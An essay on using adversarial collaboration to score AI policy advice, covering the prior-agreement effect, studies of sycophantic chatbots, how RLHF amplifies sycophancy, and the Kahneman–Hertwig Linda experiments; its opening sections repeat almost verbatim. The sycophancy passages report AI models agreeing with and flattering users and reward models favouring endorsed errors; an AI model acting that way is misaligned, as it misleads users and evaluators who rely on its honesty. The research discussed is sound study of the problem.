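# Adversarial collaboration between evaluators who disagree about AI advice

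## Why do evaluators with opposed views rate the same AI advice differently?

Adversarial collaboration is a way for people who disagree about a question to investigate it together. Before seeing any results, they agree on the test, how they will interpret it, and what would change each person's mind. A neutral third person usually oversees the procedure. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed it for researchers with rival hypotheses, who would usually run their own experiments and publish replies to each other. Researchers have since used it to study theories of consciousness, political psychology and forecasts of AI risk.

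Adversarial collaboration is a natural fit for evaluating AI advice. People now ask language models about strategy and policy, and someone has to read and score the answers to determine how good they are. On contested questions, the people scoring the answers have their own views.

Suppose a trade ministry asks an AI system whether to restrict exports of advanced chip-making machines to a rival country. The system recommends restricting only the newest machines, on the grounds that the rival would need most of a decade to build its own, and only if two other supplier countries join. Two officials score the memo out of ten. One has argued for export controls for years and gives it an 8. The other thinks that controls mostly push rivals to do without imports, and gives it a 3. (The ministry and its officials are imaginary.)

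Waiting for the outcome won't tell the officials much about who scored the advice better, whereas they could check a forecast of tomorrow's rain in a day. Say the ministry follows the advice and five years later the rival's chip industry is well behind. The supporter credits the control. The opponent replies that the rival would have been further behind without it, because the control set off a wave of state investment in domestic machines. To choose between them, one would need to know what would have happened had the ministry not followed the advice, which nobody can observe. A recession, a subsidy programme and some smuggling over those five years also affect the same numbers the control was supposed to move. And the ministry needs the scores now, since it has to decide whether to use the system again next month.

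Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether one memo gave good advice. Good advice sometimes fails through bad luck, and luck can't average out over a single export control.

### The prior-agreement effect

The scores depend on the officials' judgement of the text, and their priors, meaning what they believed about the question before reading the advice, influence that judgement. The prior-agreement effect is the tendency to rate advice higher because it agrees with what one already believes. Psychologists found this effect in ratings of research long before anyone rated AI systems.

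In the classic experiment, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with strong and consistent opinions, half in favour and half against. Each student read two fictitious studies, one reporting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card with the result, then read a description of the method along with criticisms of it, and then scored how well the researchers had done the work and how convincing it was, on a scale from −8 to 8. One study tracked murder rates over time and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The experimenters varied which design supported which conclusion, so a preference for one research method could not explain a general preference for one conclusion.

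In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) reprinted the original ratings next to those from their 2014 online replication with 118 participants.

| Experiment and group | Pro-deterrence study: how well done | Anti-deterrence study: how well done | Pro-deterrence study: how convincing | Anti-deterrence study: how convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues, 24 proponents of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
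| Lord and colleagues, 24 opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Guess and Coppock, 50 proponents | 4.02 | 0.78 | 4.00 | −0.10 |
| Guess and Coppock, 68 opponents | −0.56 | 2.25 | −1.54 | 0.68 |

In 1979 the two camps' ratings of how well the researchers had conducted the pro-deterrence study differed by 3.6 points. In the replication, the gap was 4.6 points. The 1979 experimenters left out the 103 students whose views were weaker or less consistent, which made the sample extreme, so a panel of ordinary evaluators would probably show a smaller gap. But evaluators of policy advice are often specialists who have already taken a position on the question, so the extreme sample may be the more relevant one.

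The 1979 paper is better known for a second claim, that both camps held their original views more strongly after reading the same mixed evidence. That claim has held up badly. The students reported how far their own views had moved, and the design had no control group. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against and found that they moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever camp they started in. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that polarization is real but infrequent. The skewed ratings are much more robust. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found them on two controversial issues, and the replication reproduced them almost exactly. People can apparently learn from a study while giving it a low rating, which is a problem for anyone who relies on their ratings.

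People also rate AI advice higher when it agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people on advice about personal conflicts (sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user). In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to a version instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified or one instructed to treat it as unjustified. Participants rated the agreeing version's answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 9%. Across the three experiments, the increase ranged from about 9% to 15%.

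Each person got a version at random, so whether it agreed with them had nothing to do with who had been right in the quarrel. The disagreeing version condemned everybody, including people who had behaved well, so it may have deserved some of its low marks. The other two experiments partly address this problem by using written dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Readers who imagined themselves as that person still gave the agreeing reply higher marks. The experiments had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much agreeing raised the ratings and how much disagreeing lowered them.

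The preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, is closer to export controls than research on quarrels with friends, as it covers four political topics, with 3,285 participants. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans in the first experiment discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. People saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If this holds for professional evaluators, asking the two officials to mark down biased advice would push their ratings further apart, because each would find the bias in the memo they disagreed with.

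### How ratings train an adviser to agree

A half-point difference on a seven-point scale matters more when developers use the ratings to train the system, as they do in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how the model picks up raters' preference for agreement.

It starts with comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which assigns every answer a number $r$ so that differences between the numbers predict the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

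$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time, it ends up with a reward about 0.41 higher than its rival. Finally, training shifts the system towards answers with high reward. In the idealised form, the trained system gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

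where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the system before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the push. Suppose that beforehand half of its answers agreed with the user. At $\beta = 1$ the share becomes 60%, the same as the raters' preference. At $\beta = 5$ it is 88%.

These percentages are an illustration and assume that all agreeing answers earn the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that agreement increases when agreeing answers are over-represented among highly rewarded answers, though a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction when the push toward high rewards is strong. They also show that the shift is close to zero when the untrained system nearly always gives the same verdict regardless of the user's stance. The shift can be much larger on a contested policy question, where the system might give either verdict.

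They then measured the tilt in public reward models. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average rewards. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that agreed with the error scored higher. Picking the highest-reward reply out of several then made the system more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. The reward favoured the correction on most prompts, which is somewhat reassuring, but a rater could look up the answers to these questions. I would not expect the same protection for the export memo, and these experiments did not test questions of that kind.

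## Why do evaluators with opposed views rate the same AI advice differently?

Adversarial collaboration is a way for people who disagree about a question to investigate it together. Before seeing any results, they agree on the test, how they will interpret it, and what evidence would change each person's mind, usually with a neutral third person running the procedure. According to the forum LessWrong's entry on the subject, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed it for researchers with rival hypotheses, as an alternative to the usual practice of each side running its own experiments and publishing replies to the other. Researchers have since used it to study theories of consciousness, political psychology and forecasts of AI risk.

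Adversarial collaboration is also a natural way to evaluate advice from AI systems. People now ask language models about strategy and policy, and someone has to read and score the answers to find out how good they are. On contested questions, these evaluators have views of their own.

Suppose a trade ministry asks an AI system whether to restrict exports of advanced chip-making machines to a rival country. The system recommends restricting only the newest machines, on the grounds that the rival would need most of a decade to build its own, and only if two other supplier countries join. Two officials score the memo out of ten. One has argued for export controls for years and gives it an 8. The other thinks that controls mostly push rivals to do without imports, and gives it a 3. (The ministry and its officials are imaginary.)

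Waiting for the outcome doesn't help the officials much in finding out who scored the advice better, whereas they could check a forecast of tomorrow's rain in a day. Suppose the ministry follows the advice and five years later the rival's chip industry is well behind. The supporter credits the control. The opponent replies that the rival would have been further behind without it, because the control set off a wave of state investment in domestic machines. To choose between them, one would need to know what would have happened had the ministry not followed the advice, which nobody can observe. Over those five years, a recession, a subsidy programme and some smuggling also affect the rival's chip output. The ministry also needs the scores now, since it has to decide whether to use the system again next month.

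Even a clear result would reveal little about whether one memo's advice was good. Good advice sometimes fails through bad luck, and luck can't average out over a single export control.

### The prior-agreement effect

The scores therefore depend on the officials' judgement of the text, and that judgement is influenced by their priors, meaning what they believed about the question before reading the advice. The tendency to rate advice higher because it agrees with one's existing beliefs is called the prior-agreement effect. Psychologists found it in ratings of research long before anyone rated AI systems.

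*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with strong, consistent opinions, half in favour and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, students saw the result first, then a description of the method and criticisms of it. They then rated how well the study was done and how convincing it was, on a scale from −8 to 8. One study used data over time and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which design was paired with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain why the two sides rated the studies differently.

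In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) reprinted the original ratings next to those from their own replication, which they ran online in 2014 with 118 participants.

| Group | Pro-deterrence study: how well done | Anti-deterrence study: how well done | Pro-deterrence study: how convincing | Anti-deterrence study: how convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, 24 proponents of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
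| 1979, 24 opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2014, 50 proponents | 4.02 | 0.78 | 4.00 | −0.10 |
| 2014, 68 opponents | −0.56 | 2.25 | −1.54 | 0.68 |

In 1979 the two camps were 3.6 points apart on how well the researchers had done the pro-deterrence study, and in the replication they were 4.6 points apart. The 1979 experimenters left out the 103 students who did not meet their selection criteria, which made the sample extreme. A panel of ordinary evaluators would probably show a smaller gap. But evaluators of policy advice are often specialists who have already taken a position on the question, so the extreme sample may be more relevant.

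The 1979 paper also claimed that both camps held their original views more strongly after reading the same mixed evidence. This claim has held up badly. The students reported how far their own views had moved, and the design had no control group. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against and found that they moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever camp they started in. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that polarization is real but infrequent. The skewed ratings have held up much better. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found them on two controversial issues, and the replication came close to the original numbers. People can apparently learn from a study while rating it poorly, so their ratings may not show how much it influenced them.

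The effect also occurs with AI advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people on advice about personal conflicts. Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with or flatter its user. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with one of two randomly assigned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The experimenters instructed one version to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Participants rated the agreeing version's answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 9%. Across the three experiments, the increase ranged from about 9% to 15%.

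People were randomly assigned a version, so agreement was no evidence of who had been right in the quarrel. The disagreeing version may have deserved some of its low ratings, because it condemned everyone, including people who had behaved well. The other two experiments partly address this objection. They used written dilemmas in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong, and readers who imagined themselves as that person still rated the agreeing reply higher. There was no neutral version for comparison, though, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from agreement raising ratings and how much from disagreement lowering them.

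A preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested 3,285 participants on four political topics, which are closer to export controls than quarrels with friends are. In the first experiment, as described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. People saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. If this holds for professional evaluators too, asking the two officials to mark down biased advice could push their ratings further apart, because each would tend to find the bias in the advice they disagreed with.

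### How ratings train an adviser to agree

Half a point on a seven-point scale matters more when developers use the ratings to train the system, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how raters' preference for agreement passes to the model.

It starts with comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which assigns every answer a number $r$ so that differences between the numbers predict the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

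$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If raters pick the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time, that answer ends up with a reward about 0.41 higher than its rival. Finally, training shifts the system towards answers with high reward. In the idealised form, the trained system gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

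where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the system before this training and $\beta$ is the strength of the push. Suppose that beforehand half of its answers agreed with the user. At $\beta = 1$ the share becomes 60%, the same as the raters' preference. At $\beta = 5$ it is 88%.

These percentages are illustrative and assume that all agreeing answers earn the same reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the general case, agreement goes up when agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards, but a few answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction when training strongly favors high rewards. Agreement barely changes when the untrained system nearly always gives the same verdict whatever the user thinks. It can change much more on a contested policy question, where the system might take either side.

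They then measured the tilt in public reward models. They took factual questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average rewards. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the replies that endorsed the error had the higher average. Picking the highest-reward reply out of several made the system more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. The reward favoured the correction on most prompts, which is somewhat reassuring, but unlike these questions, the export memo has no known answer for a rater to look up.

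Raters might favour answers that agree with the user out of politeness, or because they share the user's belief, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. They conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. An official who questions an AI system and then grades it is in this position. Recruiting equal numbers of supporters and opponents doesn't necessarily fix this, because training can still reward agreement with whatever stance the prompt reveals. The system would then recommend controls to a supporter and warn an opponent against them.

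### When a gap between raters is not an error

The two officials can rate the advice differently without either being biased. Suppose the system is right about such questions 70% of the time, and it recommends the control. An official who was 90% sure beforehand that the control would work should now be about 95% sure that the recommendation is right. A colleague who started at 20% should end at about 37%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly and become more favourable to the control, yet they are nearly 60 percentage points apart on whether the advice is correct.

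The same reasoning extends, up to a point, to judgements of method. Someone who knows of twenty decent studies that found no deterrence has some reason to suspect a flaw in a twenty-first that finds a large effect. So the 1979 ratings don't by themselves prove that the students reasoned badly. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, search harder for refutations and consequently judge them weaker. Spending extra time on a surprising claim is sensible, but a problem arises when people miss the same flaw in an argument they agree with because they didn't look for it.

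An evaluator's prior should also have no effect on some scores. Whether the memo gives a source for its claim about the rival's timetable has the same answer for both officials, so if their scores on that differ, at least one of them has made a mistake. Another mistake is double counting, where the opponent marks the evidence as weak because it conflicts with his view, then cites its weakness as a further reason for that view.

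A reader's prior can be reasonable and still make their ratings less useful. If the ministry picks or trains its adviser using ratings that mostly reflect its officials' opinions, the adviser will repeat opinions the ministry already knows.

### What the opponents would agree on

Applied to the memo, adversarial collaboration means that the two officials settle how they will score it before they see it. The arbiter is the neutral person who records their predictions, settles procedural disputes and holds the data. The rubric is a written list of criteria, with a scale and a weight for each: for instance, "states the assumptions on which the recommendation depends", from 0 to 4, for a fifth of the total. An anchor fixes what a given score means. It could be a sample answer, or a description such as "4: names each assumption and explains how the recommendation would change if it were false".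 Preregistration is a dated public record of the predictions and the planned analysis, made before anyone sees the data. (Cheng and colleagues preregistered all three of their experiments.)

The officials would also look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a disputant's view on the main dispute. The crux might be whether the rival can build its own machines within five years. Each official would also make a recorded concession, stating beforehand what would change their rating or view. The opponent might commit to raising his score if the memo showed that the other two supplier countries were willing to join.

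Debaters, by contrast, aim to win over an audience. They can choose whichever standard favours their side after seeing the memo, and they don't have to say what would count as losing.

Averaging the scores of opposed raters takes less work than adversarial collaboration, and it works if their biases are equal and opposite. In the 1979 data, the biases were not exactly equal. A panel with equal numbers from each camp would have rated the pro-deterrence study 0.65 points higher than the other study for how well it was done. With three proponents to each opponent, that lead would have grown to 1.9 points, and with three opponents to each proponent, the other study would have led by 0.6. The verdict therefore depends heavily on who picks the panel. Averaging an 8 and a 3 also doesn't show the ministry what the officials disagree on.

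A group seeking consensus aims for a shared verdict, which it can reach because the more junior official gives way. Adversarial collaborators have to agree only on the procedure. In Kahneman's version, each side can publish its own interpretation of the results. Likewise, the two officials could end with scores of 8 and 3, provided they had followed the rubric and could identify the criteria they disagreed on.

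## How did Kahneman and Hertwig's procedure work, and what did it settle?

Two researchers who disagreed about goals at work published an adversarial collaboration thirteen years before the best-known attempt by Kahneman, who usually gets the credit for the method. Gary Latham had found that it made little difference whether people helped to choose a goal or were given one. Miriam Erez had found that people performed better when they discussed a goal in a group and accepted it. In 1988 Latham, Erez and Edwin Locke reported four experiments that Latham and Erez had designed together, with Locke as mediator.

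Latham and Erez went through each other's studies and, with Locke present, listed the differences in method that might explain their conflicting results. Some of these differences had never appeared in print, according to *It Was Science at Its Best*, Christopher Castille's retrospective for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Latham's experimenters thanked people and told them the goal was difficult but attainable, while Erez's gave them a score to reach and a time limit. Half of Erez's participants had also set their own goals before the experimenters gave them new ones, which may have annoyed them. The two eventually agreed that a goal works as well when someone assigns and "sells" it as when people help set it. They did not settle everything, and they wrote separate commentaries on the results.

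Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) presented adversarial collaboration as a new method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Four months later, they apologised to Latham, Erez and Locke in an *Erratum* (2001) for missing their article. The 2001 paper is still a good example of the procedure because it contains the opponents' predictions, the data, two conflicting interpretations and a list of rules for others who want to use it. Kahneman's opponent was Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, and Barbara Mellers was the arbiter.

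### Linda and the word "and"

The dispute went back to a story about a woman called Linda that Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky used in the early 1980s. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright. As a philosophy student she cared about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. When they asked people how probable various statements about her were, most thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

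This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If $T$ stands for "Linda is a bank teller" and $F$ for "Linda is a feminist", then

$$P(T \cap F) = P(T)\,P(F \mid T) \le P(T)$$

since $P(F \mid T)$ is at most 1. This is the conjunction rule, and psychologists speak of a conjunction effect when people give the combination a higher estimate than its less likely part. Tversky and Kahneman explained the effect by the representativeness heuristic: people judge how probable a description is by how closely the person resembles it, and Linda looks more like a feminist bank teller than like a typical bank teller.

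The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that errors of this kind shrink or disappear when people think in counts instead of probabilities. When he and Hertwig asked people how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers active in the feminist movement, the error disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky replied that seeing both questions together gives people a strong hint about the right answer. When they put each question to a separate group, still in the form of counts, the group asked about "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average estimate than the group asked about "bank tellers".

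Hertwig objected that "and" is ambiguous. If someone says "We invited friends and colleagues to the party", the guests include friends who are not colleagues. A participant who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" this way counts everyone who is either, and should give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. Hertwig tested this on groups of 30 students in Munich, who estimated how many of 1,000 women fit a description. Their average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of those who got the "and" wording, 30% asked the experimenter which meaning was intended.

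Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but he did not believe that his participants had misread it. Like Hertwig, he expected no effect with "who are", because he thought it pushed people strongly towards the overlap, so that phrase could not separate their theories. Hertwig then proposed "bank tellers and are feminists", which is awkward English but hard to read as "either". Kahneman accepted the phrase, and they recorded their predictions. Hertwig expected the conjunction effect to disappear once the ambiguity was gone, and Kahneman expected it to survive. Kahneman also proposed "feminist bank tellers", which has no conjunction word, and predicted an effect there too.

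### The three experiments

Mellers collected the data. Every participant read about Linda and answered the question "Of 100 people like Linda, how many are...?" for only one category, so all comparisons are between groups of participants. Participants also read about James, a gifted and rebellious man from a Bohemian family who dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. The categories for James were "artists" (likely), "Republicans" (unlikely) and combinations of the two.

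The three researchers designed the first experiment together. Besides the target, each student estimated one filler, a category unrelated to the dispute ("high school teachers" for Linda). After seeing the results, Hertwig proposed an experiment with no filler, and Kahneman proposed one with five, in which students ranked all the categories before estimating them. The table gives the average estimates for Linda.

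| Category | Joint experiment, one filler (about 108 per group) | Hertwig's experiment, no filler (about 96 per group) | Kahneman's experiment, five fillers (about 40 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Feminists" | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| "Bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "Bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "Bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction for "and are" held in the joint experiment. The estimate was almost 16 points above the one for bank tellers and practically the same as for plain "and". His "feminist bank tellers" also produced an effect, at 32.3. Neither man had expected an effect from "bank tellers who are feminists", but it produced one, at 34.6.

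Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig could immediately explain why James produced no conjunction effect with any phrase, including plain "and". In hindsight, they noticed that students had put artists only 12 points above Republicans, but feminists more than 33 points above bank tellers, which left less room for an effect with James. They also suspected that James's filler item, "unemployed", had squeezed the other estimates together, because its average of 55 was higher than that for "artists". Hertwig therefore wanted to drop fillers altogether.

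Hertwig's own experiment produced the result he had predicted for the joint one. Plain "and" still produced a conjunction effect, while the result for "and are" was within half a point of that for bank tellers. The pattern was the same for James and for a third character, Bill. Then, in Kahneman's experiment, which used a ranking task and five filler items, the effect returned for both phrases and both stories.

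### Two readings of the same table

Kahneman called Hertwig's result "a complete surprise". On his theory, mentioning a social category brings a typical member to mind, and people judge by resemblance unless something strongly reminds them that one group contains the other, such as seeing both questions at once. Nobody in Hertwig's experiment saw both questions, and the change he had proposed was only to drop the unrelated question about high school teachers. Yet the effect vanished when the wording was "and are" and persisted when it was "and", as would be expected if some people read "and" as "either".

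Kahneman still didn't accept the ambiguity explanation. He wrote that the joint experiment and his own had "conclusively rejected" it, because "and are" behaved just like "and" in both, and he saw no reason for the ambiguity to matter only when there was no filler. He proposed instead that a filler invites people to compare categories, which favours judging by resemblance. Without one, people look hard at the single phrase and notice that "and are" restricts the group. He admitted that he had come up with this after seeing the data.

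Hertwig thought that the ambiguity of "and" explained his own experiment well, and he agreed that it seemed to matter less in the other two. But he blamed the fillers for the effect in Kahneman's experiment. The estimate for "bank tellers" was 21.4 in his experiment and 14.3 in Kahneman's, while the estimates for "and are" and "feminists" were nearly the same in both. He concluded that the fillers had created a conjunction effect by lowering the baseline, and that the choice of fillers could make the effect appear or disappear. He also had doubts about comparing separate groups at all, since it can lead to absurd conclusions about whether people's judgments are consistent, although he had agreed to three experiments that did this.

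The data are weaker than either reading suggests. Kahneman's experiment had only about 40 people per group. Its gap between "and" and "and are" was 3.6 points, with a standard error of almost 5 (calculated from the paper's standard errors), so it could not rule out a gap as large as the 8.6 points in Hertwig's. Of the two experiments Kahneman relied on, only the joint one is strong evidence against ambiguity. The three experiments also differed in more than their fillers. The joint experiment was part of a take-home questionnaire that Ohio State students completed for course credit, Hertwig's paid other Ohio State students a dollar, and Kahneman's used Berkeley students who volunteered in class. None of them randomly assigned people to have a filler or not, although both explanations depend on that comparison.

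Kahneman and Hertwig came to agree that fillers make people compare and that comparing makes conjunction effects more likely, but they disagreed about how comparing affects people's thinking.

### The eight suggestions

The paper's rules for adversarial collaboration began as a protocol by Kahneman, which the three collaborators later adapted into suggestions that would have made their own experience better. The rules therefore partly reflect what went wrong. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman recalled that the episode took a long time and was "sometimes quite unpleasant", because he and Hertwig both wanted to win and didn't fully trust each other. They even argued about exactly what they had predicted. Below are the eight rules and what each is meant to prevent.

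1. Before writing a critique, propose joint research, and bring in a trusted colleague as arbiter if the theories or the laboratories' habits are far apart. This replaces the usual exchange of replies, in which, in Kahneman's experience, critics go for the weakest argument and hardly anyone concedes anything.
2. Agree on the details of a first study. Each side identifies results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and says how it would interpret results that go against its theory. The arbiter writes all this down, so that nobody can later misremember what they committed to.
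3. If the dispute involves unpublished data, include a replication that both sides accept. Otherwise they can go on arguing about an experiment that only one of them has run. (Hertwig's Munich data were unpublished, and his "who are" result did not reappear in the joint experiment.)
4. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more. The side that dislikes the first result then has something to do other than walk out.
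5. Commit to one article with everyone as an author. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and the opponents write separate discussions if they still disagree. The arbiter enforces a length limit, so that neither can bury the other in text. Anyone with more to say adds a footnote telling readers where to find it.
6. Put the data under the arbiter's control. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other and explain what happened, so a disappointed participant can't suppress the result.
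7. Work quickly, to deadlines set beforehand, because delay breeds quarrels.
8. Give the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish, and warn the editors that demands for major revisions may be impossible to meet. A reviewer who wants one section rewritten could reopen a text that two opponents have only just managed to agree on.

The second suggestion is probably the most important, and it comes from a problem Kahneman had encountered long before he worked with Hertwig. In the 1980s he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, then run the experiment and get that result. Within minutes she would find a reason why it fitted her theory. When she did the same to him, he also found a reason. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit".

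Kahneman's explanation is that people reason forward from a theory to what it implies. Reconciling the theory with an unwelcome result takes an extra assumption, which is hard to think of in advance, so people provisionally concede that the result would count against them. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it and easily find the assumption. A written record doesn't prevent this, but it lets readers see which explanations came before the data. In 2001, they could see that Kahneman had predicted an effect for "and are" and explained its disappearance only later.

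The fourth suggestion uses the same hindsight. Hertwig's idea of removing the filler came from puzzling over James, and it led to the most interesting result in the paper. The limit of one extra study each also matters, because the three could easily have thought of more. Kahneman later said that researchers don't fully realise how far they choose experiments that are likely to favour their own theory, and the extra studies fit this well, since Hertwig's and Kahneman's each supported the view of the man who proposed it. Either of them working alone could have published his own experiment, preregistered and honestly reported, and readers would not have learned how much depended on the fillers. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that preregistration and data sharing improve transparency, but that a team without rivals in it may still design a study that poorly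 captures the conditions that matter.

The arbiter has considerable powers but no say over who is right. Friends may not need an arbiter. Kahneman told the website Big Think that friends can often agree on the experiment by themselves, provided that they write up the results "in two voices". Where trust is lower, the arbiter's control of the data keeps a reluctant participant from blocking publication. In the trade ministry, an arbiter who held both officials' scores could report them even if one official regretted his and wanted to start again.

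### The 2021 replication

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered study of 1,032 people recruited online in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups of roughly 250 to 260. Everyone read both stories and estimated one category for each. The study used no fillers, so its design was closest to Hertwig's experiment, in which "and are" had made the effect disappear.

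| Category | Linda, 2001 (Hertwig's experiment) | Linda, 2021 | James, 2001 (Hertwig's experiment) | James, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely ("feminists" / "artists") | 47.7 | 58.4 | 45.1 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely ("bank tellers" / "Republicans") | 21.4 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 18.4 |
| Both, with "and" | 30.4 | 18.8 | 42.7 | 15.2 |
| Both, with "and are" | 21.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 15.6 |

In the Linda problem, both phrases produced a conjunction effect of about 9 or 10 points, or half a standard deviation. The two effects differed by less than one point, and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 5 points. Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that the ambiguity explanation had no support and that the Linda results favoured Kahneman's view.

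The James story produced no conjunction effect. The estimates for both combinations were slightly below the estimate for "Republicans", as the conjunction rule requires. Because plain "and" produced no effect, there was nothing for ambiguity to explain, so Chandrashekar and colleagues treated James as inconclusive. They suggested that his description doesn't fit an artist as well as Linda's fits a feminist, and the estimates support this (36 for artist, 58 for feminist). Earlier research had found that the effect is more common when one part of the combination seems likely and the other very unlikely, as with Linda. So people don't break the conjunction rule every time they read a vivid description, and a theory of the effect has to explain when they do.

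The replication is awkward for both Hertwig and Kahneman. Hertwig's best evidence was the gap between "and" and "and are" when there was no filler, and it disappeared in a much larger sample. Kahneman had explained that gap by saying that without a filler, people study the phrase and notice that "and are" is restrictive. If so, the gap should have reappeared in 2021. His original prediction did better than the explanation he replaced it with when the experiment went against him. He could have replied that people answering online surveys read less carefully than students, which is possible, but this would be another explanation found after the result. The gap both men tried to explain may have been partly chance. The replication also left out fillers, so it did not test the one conclusion they had agreed on.

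### What counted as success

Kahneman and Hertwig agreed beforehand on the phrase, the stories, how to ask the question and the number of experiments. They recorded opposite predictions, and both accepted the data that Mellers collected. But they didn't settle which of the three experiments was the fair test, and each had a reason to discount the one that went against him. Kahneman thought the missing filler had put people in an unusually analytical frame of mind, and Hertwig thought the extra fillers had distorted the estimates. They had agreed on how to interpret the results they foresaw, but neither had foreseen that fillers would matter so much. They also didn't ask participants directly how they had understood the phrase. Kahneman later suggested having participants mark their interpretation on a Venn diagram, which would have tested Hertwig's claim more directly than any of the three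 experiments.

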